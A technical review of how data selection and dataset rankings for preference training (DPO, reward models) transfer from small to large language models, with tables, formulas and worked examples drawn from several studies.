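A few experiments include all the runs needed to calculate the share of the gain kept. One of them, *BLADE* (2026), used the 1.1B model TinyLlama to select individual tokens of training text, instead of whole examples, for Llama-2-7B. None of the experiments in the table uses preference pairs. For *SPICE*, the random score is the average of its separate results on the same three tests.

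| Study | Selector | Target | Random | Selector's choice | Target's own choice | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SPICE* | Qwen2-0.5B | Qwen2-7B | 64.7 | 67.0 | 67.2 | 92% |
| *SPICE* | LLaMA2-7B | Qwen2-7B | 64.7 | 66.1 | 67.2 | 56% |
| *BLADE* | TinyLlama-1.1B | Llama-2-7B | 32.3 | 37.2 | 43.8 | 43% |
| Sun and colleagues, 5% of data | Fine-tuned copy | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 93.0 | 93.2 | 100.8 | 3% |
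| Sun and colleagues, 10% of data | Fine-tuned copy | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 95.3 | 97.8 | 102.6 | 34% |
| Sun and colleagues, 15% of data | Fine-tuned copy | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 93.8 | 101.7 | 102.7 | 89% |

The shares vary too much to support a general rule about size. *BLADE* suggests that the 1.1B model may discard "hard but learnable" material as noise. The capacity hypothesis predicts this loss when a small model selects data by what it can learn itself. *SPICE* selects for variety among gradients, which may depend less on the selector's ability. Its 92% is uncertain, though, because the results for the 0.5B and 7B selectors differ by only one HumanEval problem.

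### The cost of a better selector

In *Scalable, Transferable Meta-network for Data Selection Requires a Different Loss* (2026), training the method's selection network with a small language model was 5.7 to 6.6 times faster than with a large one, but kept 78% to 84% of the average score.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues report that DPO on all the UltraFeedback preference pairs took 33.6 processor-hours for Llama-3.1-8B. Training on 30% of the pairs took 10.1 hours, plus 8.5 hours to score the pairs with the 3B model. If compute grows in proportion to model size, the same procedure for a 70B target would take roughly the following numbers of hours.

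| Scorer | Scoring | Training the 70B target | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (all pairs) | 0 | 294 | 294 |
| 3B | 9 | 88 | 97 |
| 8B | 23 | 88 | 111 |
| The 70B target itself | 198 | 88 | 287 |

With a 70B target, replacing the 3B scorer with an 8B one adds about 14 hours, or 5% of the time needed to train on all the data. Even a small improvement in the selection could justify that. Scoring with the target uses up nearly all the time that selection saves, so it makes sense only if the selected data produce a better model. None of these preference studies compares a small scorer's scores with the target's own for targets larger than 7B, so a developer can estimate how much time a small scorer would save at 70B but not how much performance it would lose.

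## Small training runs as predictors of large ones

A developer choosing between several datasets can train a small model on each, then train the large model on the one that gave the best results. This only requires rank transfer, meaning that the datasets rank in the same order at both model sizes.

Most of the evidence on rank transfer comes from pretraining and SFT. Two small studies test it on whole preference datasets, neither with a model above 8B parameters. No published study appears to have ranked the same preference datasets at both 8B and 70B.

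### Ten pretraining datasets

Khaddaj and colleagues trained language models with 40M to 760M parameters on each of ten pretraining datasets and measured their losses on six test sets. Larger models trained on proportionally more text, so the 57M model used 175 times less compute than the 760M model. The two models' losses were still generally highly correlated across the ten datasets.

The smallest model, with 40 million parameters, used 370 times less compute. Its losses still tracked the large model's on four of the test sets, but less well on SQuAD and TriviaQA, which both test question answering. The strength of rank transfer can therefore vary between tests, even with the same models and data.

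A small model can be useful for ranking even when it does poorly on a test. On HellaSwag and COPA, two multiple-choice tests of common sense, some small models did no better than random guessing, yet their losses correlated strongly with the large model's. Loss depends on the probability a model gives the right answer, which can rise long before that answer becomes the most probable one.

Khaddaj and colleagues also tried a harder task than ranking ten very different datasets. They used models with 125 to 760 million parameters to select training examples for the 760M model from a single pool of text. Every selector beat random selection by a wide margin on SQuAD and on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word. The gain began to shrink when the selector's compute fell to about a quarter of the large model's, which here means about half as many parameters. Selecting examples within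 one pool may therefore require a closer match in size than ranking very different datasets.

*AutoData* (2026) reports that models with 8 to 20 layers predicted held-out text better when trained with pretraining recipes found using a small model than with any of four baselines. Recipes that stay good as models grow are often all a developer needs, but this result doesn't show that these were still the best available at 20 layers.

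### The learning rate as a confound

Changing the learning rate can change which dataset gives better results, even when model size stays the same. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with a 125M model and two versions of a web dataset, one with stricter removal of duplicated text. The looser version gave better results at the lower of two similar learning rates, while the stricter version did better at the higher rate.

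To see how much this affects rank transfer, they compared 23 pretraining datasets in more than 20,000 training runs, using models of up to 1 billion parameters. They tuned the large model's settings separately for each dataset, as a developer would before a real run. When the small models used standard learning rates, their dataset rankings correlated with the large model's at below 0.75. With learning rates below 0.0001, the correlation rose above 0.92 for all three small models.

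Wang and colleagues explain the effect by considering a single training step with learning rate $\eta$. The change in validation loss is approximately

$$\Delta \ell_{\text{val}} \approx -\eta\, a + \frac{\eta^2}{2}\, c$$

where $a$ measures how well the dataset's gradient lines up with the validation gradient, and $c$ measures how sharply the validation loss curves along the step. At a low rate, the first term dominates and the dataset with the larger $a$ wins. At a higher rate, the curvature term can outweigh it.

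Suppose dataset A has $a = 10$ and $c = 400$, and dataset B has $a = 8$ and $c = 100$. At a learning rate of 0.001, one step on A lowers the loss by 0.0098 and one step on B lowers it by 0.0080, so A is better. At 0.02, the reductions are 0.12 for A and 0.14 for B, so B is better. The order flips at a learning rate of about 0.013.

This can create an apparent size effect, because developers often train larger models at lower learning rates. If the small model is trained at 0.02 and the large one at 0.001, B does better on the small model and A does better on the large one, even though $a$ and $c$ are the same. A plot of the results against parameter count would suggest that larger models need different data. Using the same rate for both doesn't solve the problem, because the flip point depends on curvature, which varies between models, so the rate could be above the flip point for one model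 and below it for the other. It is fairer to try several rates for each combination of model and dataset and compare the best result from each.

The same risk exists in preference training. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) reports that DPO settings don't transfer reliably between model sizes or between preference datasets. The best learning rate generally fell as Qwen3 models grew, but the ranking of settings sometimes changed sharply between models of neighbouring sizes.

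Very low learning rates may be a poor remedy with DPO. A small model trained at a very low rate would hardly leave its starting point, where every pair has the same weight. Its results would show which dataset pushes the model in a useful direction at first, but not what happens once hard or mislabelled pairs dominate the gradient, which is the stage the capacity hypothesis is about. Wang and colleagues tested their remedy only on single-pass pretraining.

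### A reversal between 50 and 80 million parameters

Wang and Kanamori found that which of two training setups worked better depended on model size, and chance can't explain the reversal. They repeated a fixed corpus of 100 million tokens a chosen number of times and added enough general text to keep the corpus at 80% of the training data. On Proof-Pile-2, a collection of mathematical text, a 50M-parameter model did better with 16 repetitions than with 8, but an 80M model did better with 8, by 0.104 nats (the usual unit of loss).

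The advantage of 8 repetitions was larger at 520M. It was 0.52 nats in one experiment and 0.51 in a second with new seeds, and all twelve paired comparisons favored 8 repetitions. A developer who had copied the setting chosen at 50M would have used twice as many training tokens and got a worse model.

Wang and Kanamori fit the results with a formula in which extra training lowers the loss, repetition raises it, and the harm from repetition grows faster with model size. A likely reason is that larger models memorize repeated text sooner. Preference datasets are small, so developers sometimes train on them for several epochs, and the number of epochs could also affect rank transfer. The direction of this effect is uncertain, since Rafailov and colleagues' 1B model showed signs of getting worse earlier in DPO than their 6.9B model.

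### High correlations and wrong choices

In this invented example, a small model and two possible large models train on the same five datasets.

| Dataset | Small model | Large model, first case | Large model, second case |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 49.8 | 45 |
| B | 29 | 50 | 50 |
| C | 24 | 44 | 44 |
| D | 20 | 40 | 40 |
| E | 12 | 33 | 33 |

In both cases, only A and B switch places in the large model's ranking, so the rank correlation is 0.9. Choosing A instead of B loses 0.2 points in the first case and 5 points in the second. The ordinary correlation between the scores is also a weak indicator of this loss, since it is still 0.94 in the second case. Most of the agreement comes from D and E, which no developer would have chosen anyway. Among A, B and C alone, the rank correlation is only 0.5.

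The cost of a wrong choice is called regret. If the developer trains the large model on the small model's top $k$ datasets and keeps the best result, the regret is

$$\text{regret}_k = \max_{i}\, V_L(D_i) \;-\; \max_{i \,\in\, \text{small model's top } k} V_L(D_i)$$

In the second case, regret is 5 points for $k = 1$ and 0 for $k = 2$. In Wang and colleagues' experiments with standard learning rates, regret could exceed 0.25 in validation loss when $k$ was small.

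Another common measure is decision accuracy, which *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) defines as the share of dataset pairs that the small model puts in the same order as the large one. *Ninety-Six Percent Correct* (2026) examines what such measures guarantee, using 25 pretraining datasets and models at 13 sizes below 1B. If a ranking puts the worst dataset first but orders the rest correctly, it misorders only 24 of the 300 pairs, for a decision accuracy of 92%. None of the 13 sizes scored above 89%, so decision accuracy alone couldn't rule out choosing the worst dataset. Even the 530M models' correlation of 0.977 with the 1B results doesn't mathematically rule out that choice. In practice, sizes with higher decision accuracy tended to lead to better dataset choices.

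#### Seven SFT subsets at 1.5B and 7B

The correlation of 0.82 in *From Instance Selection to Fixed-Pool Data Recipe Search for Supervised Fine-Tuning* comes from seven subsets that a search produced with Qwen2.5-1.5B. The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-7B on each subset. The scores are averages over four tests of knowledge and reasoning.

| Rank at 1.5B | Score at 1.5B | Score at 7B | Rank at 7B |
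|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.2 | 51.9 | 2 |
| 2 | 42.0 | 51.9 | 1 |
| 3 | 39.1 | 49.2 | 5 |
| 4 | 36.3 | 51.8 | 3 |
| 5 | 34.8 | 50.3 | 4 |
| 6 | 25.9 | 39.5 | 7 |
| 7 | 25.7 | 44.5 | 6 |

The best subset at 1.5B came second at 7B by only 0.02 points, so choosing it would have made little difference. The third and fourth subsets are a clearer example of rank transfer failing. The third led by 2.8 points at 1.5B but trailed by 2.5 at 7B. Three runs of one 1.5B recipe with different seeds had a standard deviation of about 0.5 points, and seed noise of that size wouldn't explain the reversal. But the researchers didn't report repeated runs at 7B.

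The two worst subsets account for much of the correlation, which falls to 0.6 without them. The range of the other five scores shrinks from 7.4 points at 1.5B to 2.7 at 7B, so their order is less certain and matters less at 7B. These figures come from a single transfer check, and the researchers treat the small model's results as only an approximate guide.

#### Using the trend across small models

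The obvious precaution is to use small runs to choose a shortlist of settings, then train the large model with each. Wang and Kanamori compared seven repetition counts on models with 35, 50 and 80 million parameters. They extrapolated the trend to predict how far each count's loss would be from the lowest loss at 520 million parameters, and shortlisted the three counts with the smallest predicted gaps. They did this for a medical corpus and a legal one, and both shortlists included the count that turned out best.

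Keeping the three best counts from the 80M model gave results that were worse by 0.21 nats on the medical corpus and 0.66 on the legal one. The trend gives an estimate of how each count's result changes with model size, which no single small model can provide. Wang and Kanamori estimate that their method, including the runs on small models, would use about 66% less compute than testing all seven counts at 520M.

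### Rankings of preference datasets

*When Data is the Algorithm* compares five preference datasets by training eight models, each with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on every dataset with DPO. The two OLMo-2 models provide the cleanest test of size because they come from the same family. The table shows their average scores on 14 tests of knowledge, reasoning, instruction-following, maths and coding.

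| Training data | OLMo-2-1B | OLMo-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 33.3 | 45.0 |
| TuluDPO | 37.6 | 48.3 |
| ORPO | 36.6 | 47.3 |
| UltraFeedback | 35.7 | 47.1 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | 35.3 | 46.5 |
| HelpSteer | 35.0 | 45.8 |

The five datasets rank in the same order at 1B and 7B, which would happen by chance only once in 120 times. The gap between the best and worst datasets also hardly changes, at 2.6 points for the 1B model and 2.5 for the 7B. (The paper's summary table swaps the ORPO and UltraFeedback scores, but the order at the two sizes still matches.) The ranking held even though the two models used different learning rates and values of $\beta$. TuluDPO was also the best of the five datasets for all the other models.

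This is good evidence that results from a 1B model can distinguish a strong preference dataset from a weak one for a 7B model. But the datasets differ greatly in size and subject. TuluDPO has about 270,000 pairs on a wide range of tasks, while Code-Preference-Pairs covers only programming. The tests also measure abilities more than the quality of open-ended answers, which a win rate measures.

The ranking was less consistent across models when two datasets performed similarly. The study's filtered mixture of 170,000 pairs, about two-thirds of them from TuluDPO, beat TuluDPO on six models and lost on two, with every gap under 1 point. It lost on the SmolLM models with 1.7 and 3 billion parameters, but the smaller OLMo-2-1B scored slightly higher with the mixture. If these small differences are real, they depend more on model family than on size.

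#### Reward models at three sizes

In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) trained reward models on four preference datasets, starting from models with 350 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. The best dataset for each kind of task was largely the same at every size. UltraFeedback gave the best results on RewardBench's chat prompts, and SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, gave the best results on the benchmark's safety prompts. SafeRLHF's advantage was larger for the smaller models.

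Shen and colleagues also tested a subset of each dataset containing only pairs whose responses clearly differ in content. The 350M model often learned more from these pairs than from an equally large random sample. For the 1B and 7B models, the choice made little difference. This fits the idea that small models need more obvious contrasts, but the three models come from different families. They suggest that a pair's value may depend on the base model, or that their measure of similarity, which comes from a very small model, is too crude to identify useful pairs for larger models.

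### Differences between pretraining and preference training

Pretraining comparisons usually use loss, which is much more precise than a win rate because it averages over many tokens. Win rates can also hide differences between datasets when models are very small. If a 0.5B model loses to GPT-4 Turbo on almost every prompt, its win rate will be near zero whichever dataset it trained on. Comparing each model with its own SFT version avoids this problem, as does averaging a reward model's scores, but neither makes the judge more reliable.

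The starting model matters more in preference training than in pretraining. A pretraining run starts from random weights, and the model learns almost everything from the candidate dataset, whereas DPO starts from the model's own SFT version, which is also its reference model. A dataset may therefore help a 1B model by correcting a common fault that a 70B model doesn't have. The two SFT models may also have different faults because they trained on different examples. Using the same SFT data at both sizes removes that cause, but not the differences due to size.

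Preference data also differs from ordinary pretraining text in having preference labels, which can be wrong. Shen and colleagues flipped 30% of the labels at random and found that their reward models still reached 79% to 95% of their peak accuracy. On RewardBench, no dataset overtook a better one as more labels were flipped, so random errors may leave dataset rankings mostly intact. The drop in accuracy varied between models. On HH-RLHF, the 7B base model fell to 79% of its peak while the 1B model kept 90%, though a chat-tuned version of the 7B model kept 93%.

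Consistent errors are more worrying than random ones. If labellers favour long answers, a ranking of datasets based on a small model that relies heavily on length may partly reflect how well each dataset teaches the model to write more. A ranking based on a larger model that relies less on length could be different.

Preference training runs are also short enough for developers to use fairly large proxies. *Olmo 3* (2025) compares nine candidate preference mixes for DPO. At the earlier estimates of 34 processor-hours for an 8B model and 294 for a 70B one, training an 8B model on each of nine datasets the size of UltraFeedback would take about as much compute as a single 70B run. Testing five such datasets at 8B and the best two at 70B would take about 760 hours, compared with 1,470 for testing all five at 70B. The second 70B run accounts for almost 300 of the 760 hours, but it shows whether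 the top two datasets swap places at 70B and how large the lead is.

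## How much preference data to keep at different model sizes

Several groups report that training on a tenth to a third of the pairs in a preference dataset works about as well as training on all of them, or better. Their models had between 1.7 and 14 billion parameters, and the best amount could be different for a 70B model.

### Ten per cent of UltraFeedback

Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, keep the pairs that two scorers both rate as clear. An 8B reward model gives the external margin, and a Llama-3.2-3B model trained with DPO on 2,000 random pairs gives the implicit margin (here without the factor of $\beta$). The two margins correlate only weakly on UltraFeedback, so each adds information. Implicit margins from a 1B and a 3B model correlate strongly, which is why the researchers use a small scorer for larger target models.

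They turn each margin $m_k$ into a number between 0 and 1 and combine the results as if they were independent probabilities that the label is right:

$$p_k = \frac{\min(\max(m_k, L),\, U) - L}{U - L}, \qquad P = \frac{\prod_k p_k}{\prod_k p_k + \prod_k (1-p_k)}$$

The lower limit $L$ is −2, and the upper limit $U$ is set so that few pairs exceed it. Suppose $U$ is 6 for both scorers. A pair with margins of 4 and 4 gets 0.75 from each scorer, and these combine to 0.90. A pair with margins of 5.2 and 0 gets 0.90 and 0.25, which combine to 0.75. One low margin greatly lowers the combined value, and a margin of −2 or less practically rules the pair out. A tie (a margin of 0) gets 0.25 here instead of 0.5, so $P$ is useful for ranking pairs but isn't a true probability.

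The table compares DPO on the top 6,000 pairs, about 10% of the data, with DPO on the full dataset. "New responses" means the starting model's Instruct version wrote the responses and a reward model labelled them. The win rates are from AlpacaEval 2.

| Starting model | All pairs, length-controlled | Best 10%, length-controlled | Gain | Gain in raw win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B after SFT | 17.3 | 19.5 | 2.2 | 3.8 |
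| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 28.6 | 30.0 | 1.4 | 3.9 |
| Llama-3-8B after SFT, new responses | 19.9 | 21.7 | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, new responses | 32.3 | 36.4 | 4.1 | 4.0 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 18.0 | 26.0 | 8.0 | 1.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 39.7 | 46.2 | 6.5 | 5.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct | 50.0 | 50.2 | 0.2 | 2.9 |

Deng and colleagues summarize these gains as 3 to 8 points, which seems to mix the two measures. The 3 is the larger Qwen model's raw gain, and the 8 is Mistral's length-controlled gain. The length-controlled gains range from 0.2 to 8.0 points. Each gain comes from a single run.

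The choice of pairs clearly mattered for the Llama models, the only ones also trained on a random 10% of the data. The selected pairs beat the random ones by 5 to 10 points, and the random ones did worse than the full dataset in all four tests. In Qi and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, a random 10% did nearly as well as the full dataset.

#### Pairs that teach the opposite

Deng and colleagues showed which pairs hurt performance by training Llama-3.2-3B on the 2,000 pairs with the most negative implicit margins, where the small scorer most strongly preferred the rejected response. On UltraFeedback the win rate was 37%, compared with 83% for random pairs. The same selection did far worse than random on helpful-and-harmless data and on Reddit summaries. This contradicts Qi and colleagues' rule, which favours pairs like these.

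The 3B model learned these pairs without trouble, and its training loss fell as quickly on them as on pairs with large positive margins. At least some "hard" pairs therefore do harm because they teach the wrong preference, which a larger model could presumably learn too. However, training on the negative pairs alone makes them easier to learn, since no other pairs contradict them.

#### New pairs in every round

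The iterative version is a form of self-play training, like Xiao and colleagues'. Each of its three rounds uses 20,000 prompts, with five responses per prompt. Keeping only the clearest 25% of pairs (5,000) in each round raised the final length-controlled win rate from 29.0% to 32.3% for Llama-3-8B and from 44.5% to 48.5% for its Instruct version. The raw win rates rose by 3.1 and 1.9 points, respectively. The method saves only training time, because the model still has to write responses to all 20,000 prompts before the selection.

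### Selecting prompts instead of pairs

In *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) rank prompts by how much a model's possible answers differ in quality. They sample five responses to a prompt, score them with a reward model, and use the Bradley-Terry formula to turn each pair of scores into the probability $p$ that one response beats the other. The preference variance is the average of $(p - 0.5)^2$ over all pairs. It is 0 if all five responses get the same score and close to 0.25 if every pair has a near-certain winner.

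They justify the measure with a proof that a prompt's DPO gradient can't exceed a constant times the cube root of its preference variance, calculated from the model's own implicit rewards. The proof doesn't fit labelled data because it averages over pairs of responses without using the labels, which give DPO its direction. Before training starts, every implicit margin is zero, so this variance is also zero. The bound would then make the gradient zero, and DPO could never begin.

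The experiments don't depend on the proof. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reached a length-controlled win rate of 34.3% after training on the top 10% of UltraFeedback prompts and 32.5% after training on all of them. Guo and colleagues put the standard error of their scores at 1 to 2 points, so the two results are roughly tied. They describe the labels in this test as human, although UltraFeedback's ratings come from GPT-4. The test didn't compare the top 10% with a random 10%, but in a separate test, the top half of the prompts beat a random half by 0.2 to 3.4 points across two models and two datasets.

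Both methods have to generate responses or score pairs for the whole dataset before discarding most of it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues, in *Data-efficient Online Training for Direct Alignment in LLMs* (2026), try to avoid this with a framework called DOTA. (They are a different team from the Zhang and colleagues who studied influence scores.) DOTA sorts prompts into clusters, generates pairs for a few prompts from each, and then draws more from the clusters whose pairs look most useful, while still sampling the others occasionally. Its usefulness score for a pair is

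$$\log \pi(y_l \mid x) - \log \pi(y_w \mid x)$$

The score is high when the model gives the rejected response more probability than the chosen one, which is nearly the reverse of what Deng and colleagues look for. DOTA presents the score as a stand-in for the size of the gradient, but the gradient depends on how fast the score changes with the weights, which can't be inferred from its current value. The score also depends on length, because each extra token lowers a response's log-probability. At an average log-probability of −1 per token, a 300-token chosen response and a 200-token rejected one give a score of 100, whatever their quality. DOTA may therefore favour pairs in which the chosen response is longer.

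Length is less likely to explain DOTA's results on nine tests with objective answers. Averaged over three runs, DOTA with 30% of the prompts came within 0.4 points of the full data at all three model sizes and beat a random 30% by 2.7 to 3.5 points. It used about a third of the compute. The DOTA team also ran Deng and colleagues' method with 30% of the pairs. That method beat random selection but trailed the full data by 0.9 to 1.4 points on all three models.

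| Study | Amount kept | Model sizes | Score compared with all the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues, fixed pairs | 2,000 pairs (2–3%) | 3B | Higher on two datasets, 1.8 points lower on a third |
| Deng and colleagues, fixed pairs | 10% | 7B to 14B | 0.2 to 8.0 points higher |
| Deng and colleagues, new pairs each round | 25% | 8B | 3.3 and 4.0 points higher |
| Guo and colleagues | 10% | 8B | 1.8 points higher |
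| The DOTA team | 30% | 1.7B to 8B | 0.3 points lower to 0.4 higher |

The percentage of data kept is hard to interpret without the size of the dataset. The best fraction for the 14B Qwen model on the Argilla data was 81%, or about 5,700 pairs. That is close to the 6,000 pairs in 10% of UltraFeedback. Selective DPO, which keeps half of UltraFeedback, uses about 30,000 pairs.

How much data to keep also depends on the training settings. Deng and colleagues matched the full dataset's results on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with only 3,000 pairs after lowering $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.01. In other runs with the same $\beta$, the models sometimes produced garbled text, and their win rates fell by more than 10 points. Lowering the learning rate or stopping after one epoch prevented this.

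### Three ways size could change the best amount

A larger model may already do much of what the preference pairs teach. If so, it needs fewer pairs, and the best amount of data falls as models grow. Extra pairs would neither help nor hurt, so the score should level off early and stay flat as data is added. Training on a random tenth of the data should also come closer to matching the full dataset at larger model sizes.

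The capacity hypothesis predicts that the best amount of preference data to keep rises with model size, because larger models can learn from rarer and subtler distinctions. If the hypothesis is right, the harder pairs should still help after wrong labels are removed.

A larger model may also memorize wrong labels in fewer passes over the data. The best amount of preference data would then fall as model size increases, but adding more than that would lower the score instead of leaving it flat, with a steeper drop for larger models. Correcting the labels should remove the drop. Wang and Kanamori's results on repeated pretraining text support this idea, but the DPO runs by Rafailov and colleagues are evidence against it.

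These effects can occur together and partly cancel. Comparing the two Qwen models is a rough test of this, because they belong to the same family and Deng and colleagues trained each model on 10% of the data and on all of it. The 10% subset raised the length-controlled win rate by 14.9 points at 7B and 13.2 at 14B. The full dataset raised it by 8.4 points at 7B and 13.0 at 14B. The advantage of the subset nearly disappeared at 14B, mainly because the full dataset improved the larger model more.

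This result fits the capacity hypothesis, but it would also fit if larger models were less easily misled by wrong labels. It is evidence against larger models fitting noise faster. If larger models needed fewer examples, that could explain the tie at 14B, but not why the other 90% of the data hurt the 7B model. Zhang and colleagues' influence study gives weak evidence in the same direction, since the gains from selection on Pythia, Llama and Qwen were smaller for the larger models.

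The evidence from Qwen is still weak. The gain from selection shrank by 6.3 points, which is more than the 4.9 needed for significance if models share prompts and seeds don't matter, but well below the 11 needed if seed noise is moderate. In raw win rate, the gain shrank by only 2.6 points. Because only two amounts were tested, the best amount could also be anywhere between 10% and 100% at either size.

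### An older theory with the opposite prediction

Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond neural scaling laws*, worked out mathematically when to keep hard examples and when to keep easy ones. Their theory is about the perceptron, a very simple classifier that multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and outputs the sign of the total. A "teacher" perceptron labels $P$ random examples, and a "student" with $N$ weights learns from them. An example is hard if it lies close to the boundary between the two classes. The quantity that matters is the number of examples per weight:

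$$\alpha = \frac{P}{N}$$

When $\alpha$ is large, training on only the hardest examples gives a much lower error than training on a random subset of the same size. When $\alpha$ is small, the hardest examples do worse than random ones and the easiest do best. This is because easy examples show roughly where the boundary is, which a student trained on few examples has not yet learned. Once a student has enough examples to learn the rough position, hard examples help it locate the boundary exactly.

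Sorscher and colleagues saw the same switch in ResNet18, an image classifier, when they varied how many images they started with.

If $N$ is a language model's parameter count, the theory contradicts the capacity hypothesis. A larger model has fewer examples per parameter on a fixed dataset, so under the theory it should do better with easier pairs. UltraFeedback has roughly 61,000 pairs, which is 0.00006 pairs per parameter for a 1B model and less than 0.000001 for a 70B model.

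#### Parameters as the wrong measure

The ResNet18 experiment suggests that the raw parameter count is the wrong number to use. ResNet18 has about 11 million weights and was trained on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, so even the full dataset has only about 0.005 images per weight. The theory describes perceptrons with ratios around 1, so by parameter count the network should always have been short of data. Yet hard examples still worked better when the network trained on most of the images.

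The parameter count is an even worse guide to how much preference data to keep for a pretrained model. The perceptron has to learn every weight from the examples, whereas a language model has already learned most of what it needs to compare two answers before it is trained on any preference pairs. The number of trainable weights also depends partly on the developer's choice of training method. LoRA can reduce it a hundredfold, yet Selective DPO, which favours easy pairs, worked both with LoRA and with all the weights trainable.

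A better measure would compare the number of pairs with the number a model needs to learn the basics of the task. If larger pretrained models need fewer, the same dataset is relatively larger for them, and the theory would then predict that harder pairs are more useful at larger sizes, as the capacity hypothesis does. No published experiment appears to test this reading on preference data, but it is compatible with Wibisono and colleagues' finding that the easiest 20% often matched or beat the full dataset, particularly for smaller models.

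The perceptron's labels are also always right, even for examples close to the boundary. In preference data, pairs close to the boundary have the least reliable labels. *Why Less is More (Sometimes)* (2025) extends this kind of theory to imperfect data. In its simulations, keeping a small set of hard examples was best only when data were abundant and the generator of the data was strong. With a poor generator, keeping all the data was best, however much there was. A larger model may therefore have enough pairs to benefit from hard ones and still do badly on them if the labels are poor.

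### Reward-model size and the number of comparisons

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) varied the size of a reward model and the number of comparisons it was trained on. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a 6B "gold" reward model to label the comparisons and treated its scores as the true measure of quality. The reward models trained on its labels had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.

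With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Beyond that point, they all improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster, which supports the idea that larger models get more out of each comparison. However, the larger models didn't need much less data to start improving, although the researchers caution that other internal findings at OpenAI contradicted this result. Four passes over the same comparisons gave no higher gold score than one, so repetition didn't substitute for new data.

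They also measured what happens when a language model, here called the policy, trains against an imperfect reward model. The gold score rises at first and then falls as the policy learns to exploit the reward model's mistakes. For reinforcement learning, the curve follows

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and its starting point. The curve peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$, with a height of $b\,e^{a/b - 1}$. Larger reward models had about the same $a$ and a smaller $b$. With $a = 1$, for example, lowering $b$ from 0.5 to 0.4 raises the peak from 1.4 to 1.8 and moves it from $d = 2.7$ to $d = 4.5$. A larger reward model therefore allows more training before the score falls. Rafailov and colleagues later found that the same formula fits win rates after DPO and similar methods, which have no separate reward model.

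Policy size mattered less. A 6B policy gained less from training than a 1.2B one, which would make sense if its outputs already scored higher under the reward model before training. Both policies peaked at almost the same $d$, so the larger one did not exploit the reward model's errors any sooner. Gao, Schulman and Hilton tested only these two policy sizes.

They didn't find a clean formula for the effect of the amount of data, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) did in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. They used a 70B gold model and trained Qwen3 reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. Each reward model then picked the best of up to 8,192 responses to a prompt. The highest gold score reached this way grew with the square root of $\log M$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation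 at all three sizes, and about 95% to 96% for the two smaller models when random noise changed a third of the labels.

Growth this slow explains why developers can discard so much data with little loss. Cutting 60,000 comparisons to a random 6,000 gives up about 36% of the improvement gained by going from 600 to 300,000. Under the formula, more randomly chosen comparisons always help. If training on only part of the data works best, the cause must be something the formula leaves out, such as consistently wrong labels, pairs that conflict with the rest or too much training.

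These numbers are hard to apply to ordinary datasets because Aouad and colleagues used 300 comparisons for every prompt. Their smallest dataset therefore covered two prompts, and their largest covered 1,000. UltraFeedback has one pair for each of about 61,000 prompts, and its pairs are probably less redundant.

The three sizes may also need different amounts of data, even though they share a formula. Each fit has its own starting level and slope, so a 4B model could gain more than a 0.6B model from every tenfold increase in comparisons.

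## Subsets defined by content: helpfulness, harmlessness, reasoning and style

Developers tend to assemble preference data by subject, with some pairs for general helpfulness, some for safety and some for skills such as maths. Each subset is meant to improve a different ability, so its value at a given model size depends on how much of that ability the model already has and uses.

### Missing, unused and existing abilities

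A small model may be unable to solve maths problems, in which case preference pairs on maths problems can teach it what a worked answer looks like but not how to reach the right result. A larger model may be able to solve a problem but often fail because it answers without working through the steps, and preference training can make it more reliable. A still larger model may already solve nearly every such problem.

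Suppose a 1B model solves 4% of a set of problems and could solve 5% with ideal prompting. The figures are 35% and 60% for an 8B model, and 93% and 95% for a 70B model. If preference training only draws out abilities the model already has, maths preference pairs can add at most 1 percentage point at 1B, 25 at 8B and 2 at 70B. Researchers who studied only the two smaller models would conclude that maths data become more valuable as models grow, while those who studied only the two larger ones would conclude the opposite.

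Preference data on other subjects may be most useful at other model sizes. Even a small model can learn to add headings, or to refuse any request that mentions a bomb. Recognizing that a question about "killing" a computer process is harmless takes more understanding. A safety subset can teach both blanket refusal and this kind of distinction, so as model size increases, the subset may become less useful on one safety test and more useful on another.

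### Helpfulness and harmlessness data from 13M to 52B

Bai and colleagues trained reward models at seven sizes on mixtures of helpfulness and harmlessness pairs. Every mixture had about 42,000 pairs, and the harmlessness share ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of 10%. Models trained on only one kind of pair did much worse than chance on the other. This makes sense because the more helpful answer to a dangerous request is often the more harmful one.

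The proportions of helpfulness and harmlessness data mattered less for larger models. Raising the weight on harmlessness from 1 to 10 while keeping all the data lowered accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% for the 13M model and 1.5% for the 52B model. The larger models' average accuracy also rose steeply once a mixture included some of whichever kind of data had been missing, then levelled off. A small harmlessness subset may therefore help a large reward model more, while its exact share matters less.

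RLHF affected coding ability even though the preference data contained little code. It lowered small code-trained models' scores on HumanEval and raised larger ones' scores. A good prompt alone worked slightly better than RLHF for the 52B code model, so RLHF was probably drawing out an ability the model already had.

Two features of the experiments may exaggerate the effect of size. Nearly all the responses in the data came from 52B models, so they were less like the small models' outputs. The general-knowledge tests also listed the answer options in the prompt, a format that helped large models and hurt small ones.

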